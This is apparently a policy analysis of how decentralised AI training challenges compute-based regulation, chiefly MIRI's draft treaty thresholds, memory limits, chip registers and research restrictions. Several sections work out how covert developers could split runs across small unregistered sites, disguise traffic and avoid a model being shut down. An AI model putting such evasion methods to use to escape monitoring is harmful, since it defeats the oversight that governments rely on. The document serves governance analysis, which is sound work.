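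This last claim depends on networks becoming larger than any company's data centres. Long points out that Bitcoin miners used 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, about 70 times the power he calculates for the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. But AI chips cost far more per watt than mining machines. Epoch AI estimates that the money invested in Bitcoin mining would pay for only about one gigawatt of AI computing. Unless networks attract much more investment than that, they would add competitors to the race instead of ending it.

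Long's case for transparency is stronger. Companies keep their training data and methods secret, so users can't tell whether somebody has planted harmful behaviour in a model. In a public run, anyone can examine the data and the code. Long goes too far when he says that this removes the whole category of risk. Participants can still sabotage a run by sending false updates, as he acknowledges elsewhere in the paper, and knowing the training data isn't enough to predict exactly how a model will behave.

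Long also argues that a network could prevent people from removing a model's safeguards. Each participant would hold only part of the model, and nobody could extract the whole without using more compute than it would take to train a new one. Long calls this property essential, because participants who own shares need a model that outsiders can't copy. The largest public runs don't have it, since Prime Intellect and Covenant AI published their complete models, which anyone can now modify. In his July article, Long also listed small add-ons that change a model's "safety profile" among the useful products of early networks, so it isn't obvious that the owners would vote to keep the safeguards.

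Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralisation is good overall, but they describe another benefit. People who own private data, such as recordings from cars or security cameras, could help train a model without handing the data over. Countries could also cooperate while keeping their data within their borders. However, keeping data private conflicts with the transparency that Long values, because outsiders can't examine training data that never leaves its owner.

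Long himself identifies the most serious objection, which he calls the "No-Off Problem". A few people can cut the power to a data centre, but a model in a decentralised network keeps running as long as enough participants stay connected. If the model earned money for its owners, they would have a reason to stay, and newcomers would have a reason to join. Long suggests that outsiders could stop a dangerous training run by joining it and sending bad updates. This would work only if the network was poor at checking its participants' work. He thinks that if the checks were nearly perfect, physically disrupting communications might be the only option left.

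Publishing a model also makes it harder to shut down, but Kryś and colleagues consider this different from running it on a peer-to-peer network. Running a published model for many users takes specialised chips, which are mostly in data centres where a government can intervene. A true peer-to-peer network might have no central place to intervene. Excluding its chips from a register would make the problem worse, because in an emergency the authorities wouldn't know whom to ask to disconnect.

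Long's arguments are about networks that operate in public. The operators of such a network could declare it to a monitor, who could easily check the declaration because the network is open. A covert developer can use the same training methods without sharing control or publishing anything, so the benefits Long describes don't justify exempting everyone with a slow connection.

### An exemption as a set of instructions

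Ball and Rahman agree that people can learn from a published threshold how to avoid it. In Hyperdimensional, Ball gives the example of "know your customer" rules, which would require data centres to check who rents their chips. Checking everyone would be extremely burdensome, so lawmakers limit the duty to large customers. Anyone who wants to avoid the check then knows how far to split a run, perhaps into only three or four parts. If slow links were exempt, a covert developer would also know which connection to use between the parts.

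Cloud companies could look for such splitting, but Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was progressing too slowly. They added that a developer could disguise the traffic by exchanging data less often.

However, every threshold has this weakness, and developers will exploit it only if doing so is worth the cost. Rahman calls the extra cost of distributed training "economically unpalatable" at present, and it rises steeply between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP. California's SB 53 mainly requires transparency and incident reports, so a company would have little reason to accept a much weaker model to avoid them.

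A ban changes this calculation because the only legal alternative to an inefficient run is then not to train the model. A developer who badly wants the model may therefore accept the inefficiency. Covert developers will make more use of an exemption as the rule gets stricter.

### Whether compute is the wrong trigger

Ball draws a more radical conclusion than the other writers. He thinks that if developers can split up training runs, governments shouldn't base lasting rules on compute at all. He accepts thresholds as a temporary way of getting the four largest American developers to talk to the government, which he thinks was the purpose of Biden's order.

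Ball sees a dilemma in any threshold meant to last. Compute becomes cheaper every year, so a fixed threshold gradually covers start-ups and other small developers, and lawmakers have to raise it. But developers also learn to do more with less compute, so the higher threshold misses models as capable as those the old one covered. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, addressed the first problem by covering only models whose training also cost more than $100 million. Ball thought the bill would still have missed OpenAI's o1 models, which improve their answers by using more compute on each question.

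Ball supports the second half of the dilemma by comparing GPT-4, which he says had 1.8 trillion parameters, with models of 8 billion parameters that matched it on important tests 18 months later. The comparison exaggerates the fall in training compute, because developers often train small models on much more text. But the compute needed to reach a given level of performance is clearly falling, and the table above shows how quickly a fixed threshold could become meaningless.

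LawAI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* describes a "governance misspecification problem", which occurs when a legal rule relies unsuccessfully on a proxy. Training compute is a proxy for how dangerous a model is, and connection speed is in turn a proxy for whether a group of chips can do the training. An exemption for slow links therefore fails if either proxy is unreliable.

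Others doubt that governments could control AI compute even if it were the right trigger. Milton Mueller, an internet governance scholar, argues that it is "just distributed computing", and that governing it would require total control over the world's distributed computing infrastructure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature, and warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. Kryś and colleagues give a partial answer. Low-communication methods change how developers can arrange their chips but not how many they need, so restrictions on selling advanced chips still work.

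Ball wants governments to build institutions that can cope with AI wherever it comes from, instead of using thresholds. He later served in the White House, where he was the main staff author of America's AI Action Plan, according to Persuasion. Before that appointment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws should cover large AI developers as organisations, not particular models or uses. A large company couldn't escape such a law by moving its chips, but the law wouldn't reveal a developer whose existence the government didn't suspect.

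One reader of Hyperdimensional agreed with Ball that decentralised training is a problem for thresholds, but thought he had underestimated it. The reader argued that most other rules rely on people agreeing to comply. When people refuse, the authorities need a way to stop them, and the reader considered compute by far the best one. In the reader's view, switching off a company's data centre is gentler than jailing its employees. The reader added that chips have no rights, while ideas and people who work for a foreign military are hard to control between countries.

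This reply exposes a gap in Ball's position. He gives good reasons to think compute is a poor way to decide which models a law should cover, but a government can use one criterion to define the duties it imposes and another tool to enforce them. It could regulate large companies as organisations and still track chips in case somebody defied the rules. If it stopped tracking chips, enforcement would have to rely more on surveillance and punishment of people. The reader's argument therefore counts against a broad exemption, although hidden chips would be no easier to find.

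Another reader objected that training across several data centres is very different from training on laptops. Ball agreed and said that he had wanted to cover both, but thought training on laptops was unlikely. Most of his argument depends only on training across several data centres.

### Who would gain power

Clark has followed the public training runs for several years, mainly because they could change the distribution of power. At present, whoever can raise enough money to buy a huge number of chips has the most influence over AI. In March 2026 he wrote in *ImportAI 449* that distributed training could move the frontier from a few "compute singletons", including his own company, to a larger federation of contributors, but only if the networks caught up. He could also imagine distributed training producing many of the models on people's own devices, while the most powerful models remained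 in company data centres.

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 409*, wrote that INTELLECT-2 could change the number of organisations able to compete in building artificial general intelligence. In December 2024 he had guessed that the first distributed training run with 30 billion parameters would come by April 2025, and INTELLECT-2 began that month with 32 billion. But INTELLECT-2 showed only that more organisations could improve an existing model, not create one.

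Clark also saw a consequence for export controls. A Chinese company such as DeepSeek, which struggled to buy enough advanced chips, could form a coalition with others in the same position and train a model on their combined stock. American controls on individual chips would still limit the coalition's total stock, however the chips were connected. A rule that covered only large clusters might not apply to the coalition at all, because no member would need to own one.

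He doesn't say whether monitors should exempt slow connections. His predictions could support either answer, depending on whether a government fears a few powerful companies more than many developers it can't identify.

### What the rule is meant to achieve

Missing a small network of chips hardly affects a reporting rule but can defeat a ban. BIS wanted information about a handful of companies and was looking for clusters of about 100,000 chips. If its proposal had taken effect and officials had missed a covert network of 32 H100s, they would still have had a nearly complete picture of the largest American clusters. Under MIRI's draft, the same 32 chips are enough for a prohibited training run.

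The two failures also differ in how long they last. A company that leaves a cluster out of one quarterly report can include it in the next. *The Closing Window* explains why a dangerous model is harder to undo. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. The largest published models take up about a terabyte, so people can copy them easily, and no inspector could confirm that a developer had deleted every copy. A ban on dangerous models therefore has to prevent even the first one from being trained.

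Barnett doesn't regard existing AI systems as catastrophically dangerous, and the regime he describes would let people continue to use them. A covert run at 10^24 FLOP would matter because of what improved methods might later achieve with that amount of compute. The gap would be less urgent if the ban on research slowed those improvements. Otherwise, even a few missed sites could be serious.

The European and Californian laws fall between a reporting rule and a ban. A company can hide where it trained a model, but it can't sell the model widely without the authorities learning that it exists. The authorities can then ask how much compute the company used. An exclusion for slow links therefore does little to weaken laws that regulate products. Laws that make developers pay for harm after it occurs depend even less on finding chips in advance. Barnett accepts that comprehensive monitoring is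 less useful to governments content with liability or safety reports, because they have accepted less certainty. He thinks that governments wanting to slow or steer AI development with high confidence would need much the same monitoring as for a complete halt.

MIRI's researchers had already recognised that different aims need different rules. Their earlier list of options for halting AI, summarised in Import AI, included finding separate compute thresholds for different regimes and tracking consumer hardware sales. Data on consumer sales would be of little use to an agency that wanted reports from the largest developers.

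The American debate in 2026 has been partly about the developers of the most capable AI systems. In June, OpenAI proposed federal rules for the country's most capable systems, a day after a White House order on advanced AI and in the same week as a bipartisan draft bill (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Such rules could exclude chips on home and office connections for now and miss very little.

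A government that starts with a reporting rule may later want a stricter one. Barnett warns that if AI chips spread too widely, their spread may be effectively irreversible, and that smuggled chips often leave no records for investigators to follow. So even if excluding slowly connected chips does no harm to a reporting rule today, it could make a future ban harder to enforce, because nobody would have recorded where those chips went.

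## Other places to draw the line

In the simulation of covert training, a limit on connection speed made a run of 10^25 FLOP impractical only when it was set below the speed of many home connections. Lawmakers who want to cover small sites with slow connections therefore need to measure something other than connection speed.

### Counting memory as well as speed

MIRI widened its draft's definition of a covered cluster in April 2026. Originally, a group of chips qualified only if its computing speed exceeded that of 16 H100s. It now also qualifies if its "accelerator memory" exceeds 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s.

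In Rahman's simulated sites, each parameter takes up about 14 to 16 bytes of memory during training, so a site with 1,280 gigabytes can train a model of at most about 91 billion parameters.

Under the old definition, developers could get more memory by choosing slower chips. Nvidia's older A100 has as much memory as an H100 but less than a third of its speed. Fifty A100s therefore stay just below the speed limit but have 4,000 gigabytes of memory, more than three times as much as 16 H100s. At Rahman's prices, the A100s cost $350,000, compared with $400,000 for the H100s.

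The memory limit forces the developer either to overtrain a smaller model or to split each replica across sites. Rahman estimates that the limit cuts the largest model an unregistered site can hold from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. He also says a developer would need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost roughly 50% more.

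MIRI's blog post, published seven weeks before the paper, says instead that the change "nearly doubles" the cost of secretly training frontier-scale models. The two figures may refer to different runs or simulator versions, and neither comes with a calculation. The fivefold increase in sites can't apply to the 10^25 run as he costs it. An extra 50% brings the hardware budget to about $46 million, which buys about 57 sites with 16 H100s each, about two-thirds more than the original 34.

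Not every version of the proposal uses the new wording. Article II on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defines a covered cluster by computing speed alone. Even in the amended draft, the article requiring governments to declare clusters describes exempt groups only as those with a "capacity" below 16 H100-equivalents.

### Which runs become more expensive

The memory limit doesn't affect the cheapest simulated run at 10^24 FLOP, which still costs $1.6 million. Each of its two sites has 16 H100s, which hold exactly 1,280 gigabytes, and the limit applies only to larger amounts. It also doesn't affect a developer who trains at a single site for two years. The change therefore does nothing to help enforce the threshold at which MIRI's draft prohibits training.

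The two largest runs, at the scale of GPT-5 and at 10^26 FLOP, also use sites with 16 H100s, so their cost doesn't change either. The limit affects only the runs in between, for which the simulated developer chose A100s or GH200s, which have up to 144 gigabytes of memory per chip. These runs range from a seven-site run matching DeepSeek-V3, which would have cost $6.3 million, to the 625-site run matching Llama 3.1-405B.

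A faster internet connection can cancel the effect even there. At 300 Mbps, the cheapest way to reach 10^25 FLOP uses 23 sites with 16 H100s each and costs $18.6 million. This arrangement complies with the memory limit but costs less than the $30.7 million the developer would have paid at 100 Mbps without the limit, though the model would be somewhat worse. Rahman notes, in another context, that a better connection costs almost nothing compared with the hundreds of thousands of dollars of hardware at each site.

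The limit may be more useful against prohibited post-training, because a developer who wants to modify a particular large model can't choose a smaller one instead. At 14 bytes per parameter, retraining all of Llama 3.1-405B takes about 5,700 gigabytes of memory. That would require at least five sites under the new limit, compared with two sites of 50 A100s before. But someone who leaves the original parameters fixed and trains only a small add-on needs much less memory. At 16 bits each, the 405 billion parameters occupy 810 gigabytes and fit on one site.

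### Who would have to register

Rahman considers the burden of the memory limit low. He says that ordinary research workstations and servers with 640 gigabytes fall well below it, and that only clusters with 4,000 gigabytes or more, usually those with at least 17 AI chips, would need to register. The figure of 4,000 must be a mistake, since 17 H100s have 1,360 gigabytes, which is already over the limit. The 50 A100s in his example have 4,000 gigabytes.

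His own hardware figures are enough to calculate how many chips of each type an owner could keep unregistered in one place. The chip in the last row is the one in Nvidia's GB200 systems.

| Chip | Memory per chip | Old limit | New limit | Speed at new limit, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 16 chips | 16 chips | 16 |
| Nvidia A100 | 80 GB | 50 | 16 | 5 |
| Nvidia GH200 | 144 GB | 16 | 8 | 8 |
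| Huawei Ascend 910B | 64 GB | 49 | 20 | 6.5 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 128 GB | 26 | 10 | 6 |
| Google TPU v5p | 95 GB | 34 | 13 | 6 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 192 GB | 7 | 6 | 14 |

Servers commonly hold eight chips. A server with eight H100s or A100s has 640 gigabytes of memory and stays exempt, as Rahman says. A server with eight of the chips used in the GB200 would have 1,536 gigabytes and the speed of about 18 H100s, which is above both limits. Rahman's point will therefore apply to fewer eight-chip servers as owners replace their hardware. The memory limit isn't the cause, because owners would have had to register the newer servers even under the original definition.

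The extra burden falls mainly on people with older chips. For example, a university with three A100 servers in one building has 1,920 gigabytes of memory but only the speed of seven or eight H100s. The original draft didn't cover these servers, but the amended one does. Owners of Huawei's chips also lose more than half of their allowance, while owners of H100s lose nothing. This could be awkward in negotiations, because the proposal depends on China and the United States leading it together.

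Registration would also involve moving some hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* requires covered clusters to be in declared facilities, and expects owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents to move their chips into larger ones. The owners would still own the chips and would use them remotely. The paper doesn't consider this very onerous because cloud customers already work this way, but a university that had to ship its servers to another city might not rate the burden as "low".

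### Gaming cards and desktop computers

The draft limits "accelerator memory" without defining the term. Rahman and MIRI both describe the change as a limit on high-bandwidth memory, the fast type used in data-centre AI chips. Gaming cards generally use GDDR memory instead. Rahman says that studios that render films on gaming cards wouldn't be affected.

Read literally, the draft could cover groups of gaming cards or desktop computers. Forty-one gaming cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each have 1,312 gigabytes in total, which exceeds the limit. In some desktop computers, the main processor and the graphics unit share memory. Eleven of these with 128 gigabytes each would also exceed the limit, although together they might be far slower than 16 H100s. Adding "high-bandwidth memory" to the definition would match the drafters' explanation and remove the problem.

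The draft also leaves unclear whether gaming cards count as AI chips. It defines AI chips as circuits designed primarily for AI, but also includes graphics processors (GPUs) in general and other hardware that people can "effectively" repurpose. There is no sharp distinction, according to its notes, which rely on a cluster's total speed instead. A later annex would have to settle the details.

A person with one gaming computer would not be covered under any of these readings. Volunteers in a shared training run could be, because chips that work together are counted together. More than 1,700 consumer cards took part in the run that Snewin describes. If gaming cards counted as AI chips and the network was faster than 16 H100s, every participant would own part of a covered cluster. The draft would then require them all to move their cards into a declared facility, which makes no sense for home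 computers.

That run used less than a sixth of the compute at which monitoring would start under the draft, and later runs with home hardware relied heavily on one company's machines. At present, a monitor would lose very little by excluding gaming cards from the memory limit. The speed limit would still apply to anyone who filled a warehouse with these cards.

### A smaller limit on speed

The draft mentions eight H100-equivalents as a possible future limit. On the drafters' assumptions, a single site would then need four years instead of two to perform 10^24 operations. It could no longer finish the run within Rahman's limit of 740 days, as it can under the memory limit.

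Halving the limit mostly means that a developer with several sites has to rent twice as many. The number of chips needed for a given number of operations stays the same. More replicas reduce efficiency, but under Epoch AI's rule doubling them requires only about 14% more compute. The extra sites do give investigators more places where someone might notice unusual activity.

A lower limit reduces quality more if it also halves the permitted memory. A site with 640 gigabytes can hold about 45 billion parameters. For the 10^24 FLOP run, the developer would have to train this smaller model on about twice as much text, or about five times the best amount for its size. In Rahman's 10^25 FLOP run, training on seven times the best amount reduced quality-adjusted compute by more than a third.

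Finding the sites would be the main difficulty. Under the drafters' timetable, governments must register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents by the first day of the agreement, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The remaining clusters, down to 16, may take two years. Each deadline roughly matches the time a cluster of that size would need to reach 10^24 FLOP alone, but cooperating sites could reach it before the authorities registered them. The drafters already rate inspections as only somewhat useful for sites of 16 H100-equivalents, and satellites as no use.

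Even a limit of eight chips per site may be too high to protect the draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, since eight H100s would reach it in about five months. Under the current limit of 16 chips, a site would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. For 10^23 FLOP to take as long, the limit would have to be 1.6 chips.

A threshold of 16 chips is also arguably too strict. On the drafters' assumptions, 16 H100s would need about 1,000 years to perform the 5 × 10^26 operations used to train the largest models of 2025. With 64 chips the same run would take 250 years, or 25 if better methods reduced the compute needed tenfold. A government worried only about models of that size could therefore leave clusters of 64 unregistered, as long as their owners didn't combine them. But 64 chips can perform 10^24 operations in six months, so whether 16 is too low depends mainly on whether 10^24 is the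 right limit on training compute.

### Adding up one owner's chips

A developer with 34 sites avoids registration because each site counts separately. If the law added up all the chips one owner controlled, the developer's 544 chips would be far over the limit, wherever they were and however slowly they were connected. Inspectors who found two full sites belonging to one company could prove a violation without showing that the sites exchanged data, which is the hardest thing to prove under the present draft.

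MIRI could add a few words to limit its definition to chips that one person or organisation owns or controls. The definition now begins with "any set of AI chips", without specifying what makes chips a set. Taken literally, that would include every chip in a country, so the drafters must have meant something narrower.

Counting by owner works best for large companies, whose purchases a government could follow across many sites, as the researchers interviewed by Transformer suggest. It works less well against a covert developer, who could set up front companies with 16 chips each. The two-site run would then need only two owners that appeared unrelated, the 34-site run would need 34, and the largest simulated run would need 4,706. Authorities would have to find out who really controlled each company, and count rented chips towards the customer's total as well as the owner's.

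The rule would not affect a single site of 16 chips or a true volunteer network, whose members own their computers separately. It would therefore have to supplement the test for chips that work together.

The burden would fall on organisations that spread out their chips for harmless reasons. A university might have four chips in each of ten departments, and an engineering company might have one in each designer's workstation. Asking them for a total once a year would be reasonable, but requiring them to move every chip into a monitored building, as the draft now does for covered clusters, would not. Households would stay far below the limit, but a chain of internet cafés with hundreds of gaming computers might exceed it unless gaming cards were exempt.

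### Registering individual chips

A government could also register individual chips rather than clusters. The drafters considered and rejected this option, and their timetable lists single chips as something authorities would "never" register.

For new chips, however, the draft comes close to such a register. Under Article VI, monitors will track all newly produced AI chips until they are installed in declared clusters. If governments followed this strictly, no new chip could legally reach the small unregistered sites that the draft exempts, and those sites would have to manage with chips made before the agreement. These would become scarcer, since the drafters note that AI chips typically last only a few years. But Article V lets owners keep groups of up to 16 chips outside declared facilities without requiring that the chips predate the agreement. The drafters would need to decide whether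 new chips qualify for this exemption.

Old chips could matter for some time. Rahman points out that distributed training can combine different types of hardware, so a developer could add older, unregistered chips to a run on newer, registered ones to push it above the threshold. The drafters expect few loose chips to remain, but they estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Many of these are probably in clusters large enough for inspectors to find, but even the lower figure is more than the 75,000 chips in the largest simulated run.

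A register wouldn't directly prevent anyone from training, but investigators could search it for suspicious patterns, such as dozens of new companies that had each bought exactly 16 chips.

The burden depends on which chips are on the list. A minimum of one H100-equivalent per chip would leave out today's gaming cards and most older data-centre chips, including the A100, which is one of the developer's most useful options. A lower minimum that included A100s might also include the fastest gaming cards, which would require many private individuals to register. The draft also requires 14 days' notice and official approval for "any planned transfer of AI chips", and it forbids owners to destroy broken chips without supervision. The drafters probably meant these rules for clusters, but the wording could also cover private owners, such as someone selling a used graphics card.

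### Restricting research

All these limits become less effective as training methods improve. MIRI's researchers say that if the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling threefold each year, the cluster size at which monitoring starts would have to fall equally fast to offer the same protection. Starting from 16 H100s, the limit would drop below a single chip after about two and a half years. At 1.5-fold a year, the rate Rahman assumes under an agreement, that would take almost seven years. The MIRI researchers doubt that anyone could monitor ordinary consumer computers and consider it morally undesirable in any case.

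They therefore want to restrict some research, including research on distributed training. Article VIII of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is an earlier, broader version of the rule. It restricts all distributed or decentralised training methods, and any methods "optimized for use on widely available or consumer hardware". That could include methods for training a small medical model across several hospitals or fine-tuning one on a gaming computer.

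The current draft is narrower. It restricts distributed methods only if they "would enable ASI development outside of monitored facilities" (ASI is artificial superintelligence), and it adds a restriction on methods specifically designed to evade the limits on training. It no longer lists consumer hardware, although its notes mention that governments might later restrict research into consumer chips that train AI efficiently. It also expressly permits research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis.

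A technical body would sort the restricted research into two categories. Researchers could continue "controlled" work if they let the body monitor it, but nobody could do, fund, teach or publish "prohibited" work. Classifying a method would often be difficult. Decoupled DiLoCo, for example, helps Google cope with hardware failures but would also help a covert developer.

The restriction would come too late for the methods in Rahman's simulation, which researchers have already published. It could still slow progress on unsolved problems, such as combining updates from thousands of replicas. A covert developer would then have to solve these problems without help from academic papers.

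Enforcement would be uncertain. The drafters put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000 people, few enough to keep track of, but about 70,000 attend the main conferences. They accept that a small group with ordinary hardware might escape notice. Such a group would be likely to work on distributed training, because the original DiLoCo experiments used models of at most 400 million parameters, which would fit easily on an unregistered site.

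This option would also do the most harm to legitimate researchers. Start-ups that train models over the internet could lose their main business, and universities could lose a way of pooling their chips. American courts might also strike down the restriction. The drafters cite the secrecy rules for nuclear research as a precedent, but acknowledge that the courts have never settled whether those rules are constitutional when applied to private researchers.

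| Option | Effect on covert training | Who bears the burden | Consumer GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory limit of 1,280 GB | about 50% higher cost at 10^25 FLOP over 100 Mbps; none for the cheapest runs at 10^24 and 10^26 | owners of A100s, Huawei chips and some Google chips | exempt only if the limit means high-bandwidth memory |
| Limit of eight H100-equivalents | twice as many sites; four years instead of two for 10^24 at one site | laboratories with two eight-chip H100 servers | one gaming computer stays exempt |
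| Adding up chips by owner | many apparently separate owners needed; no effect on a single site | universities and companies with scattered chips | households exempt; large fleets may count |
| Register of individual chips | no direct limit, but a list for investigators | every owner of a chip above the minimum | exempt if the minimum is one H100-equivalent |
| Research restrictions | slower progress; published methods remain available | researchers and decentralised-training start-ups | no longer listed, but governments could add them |
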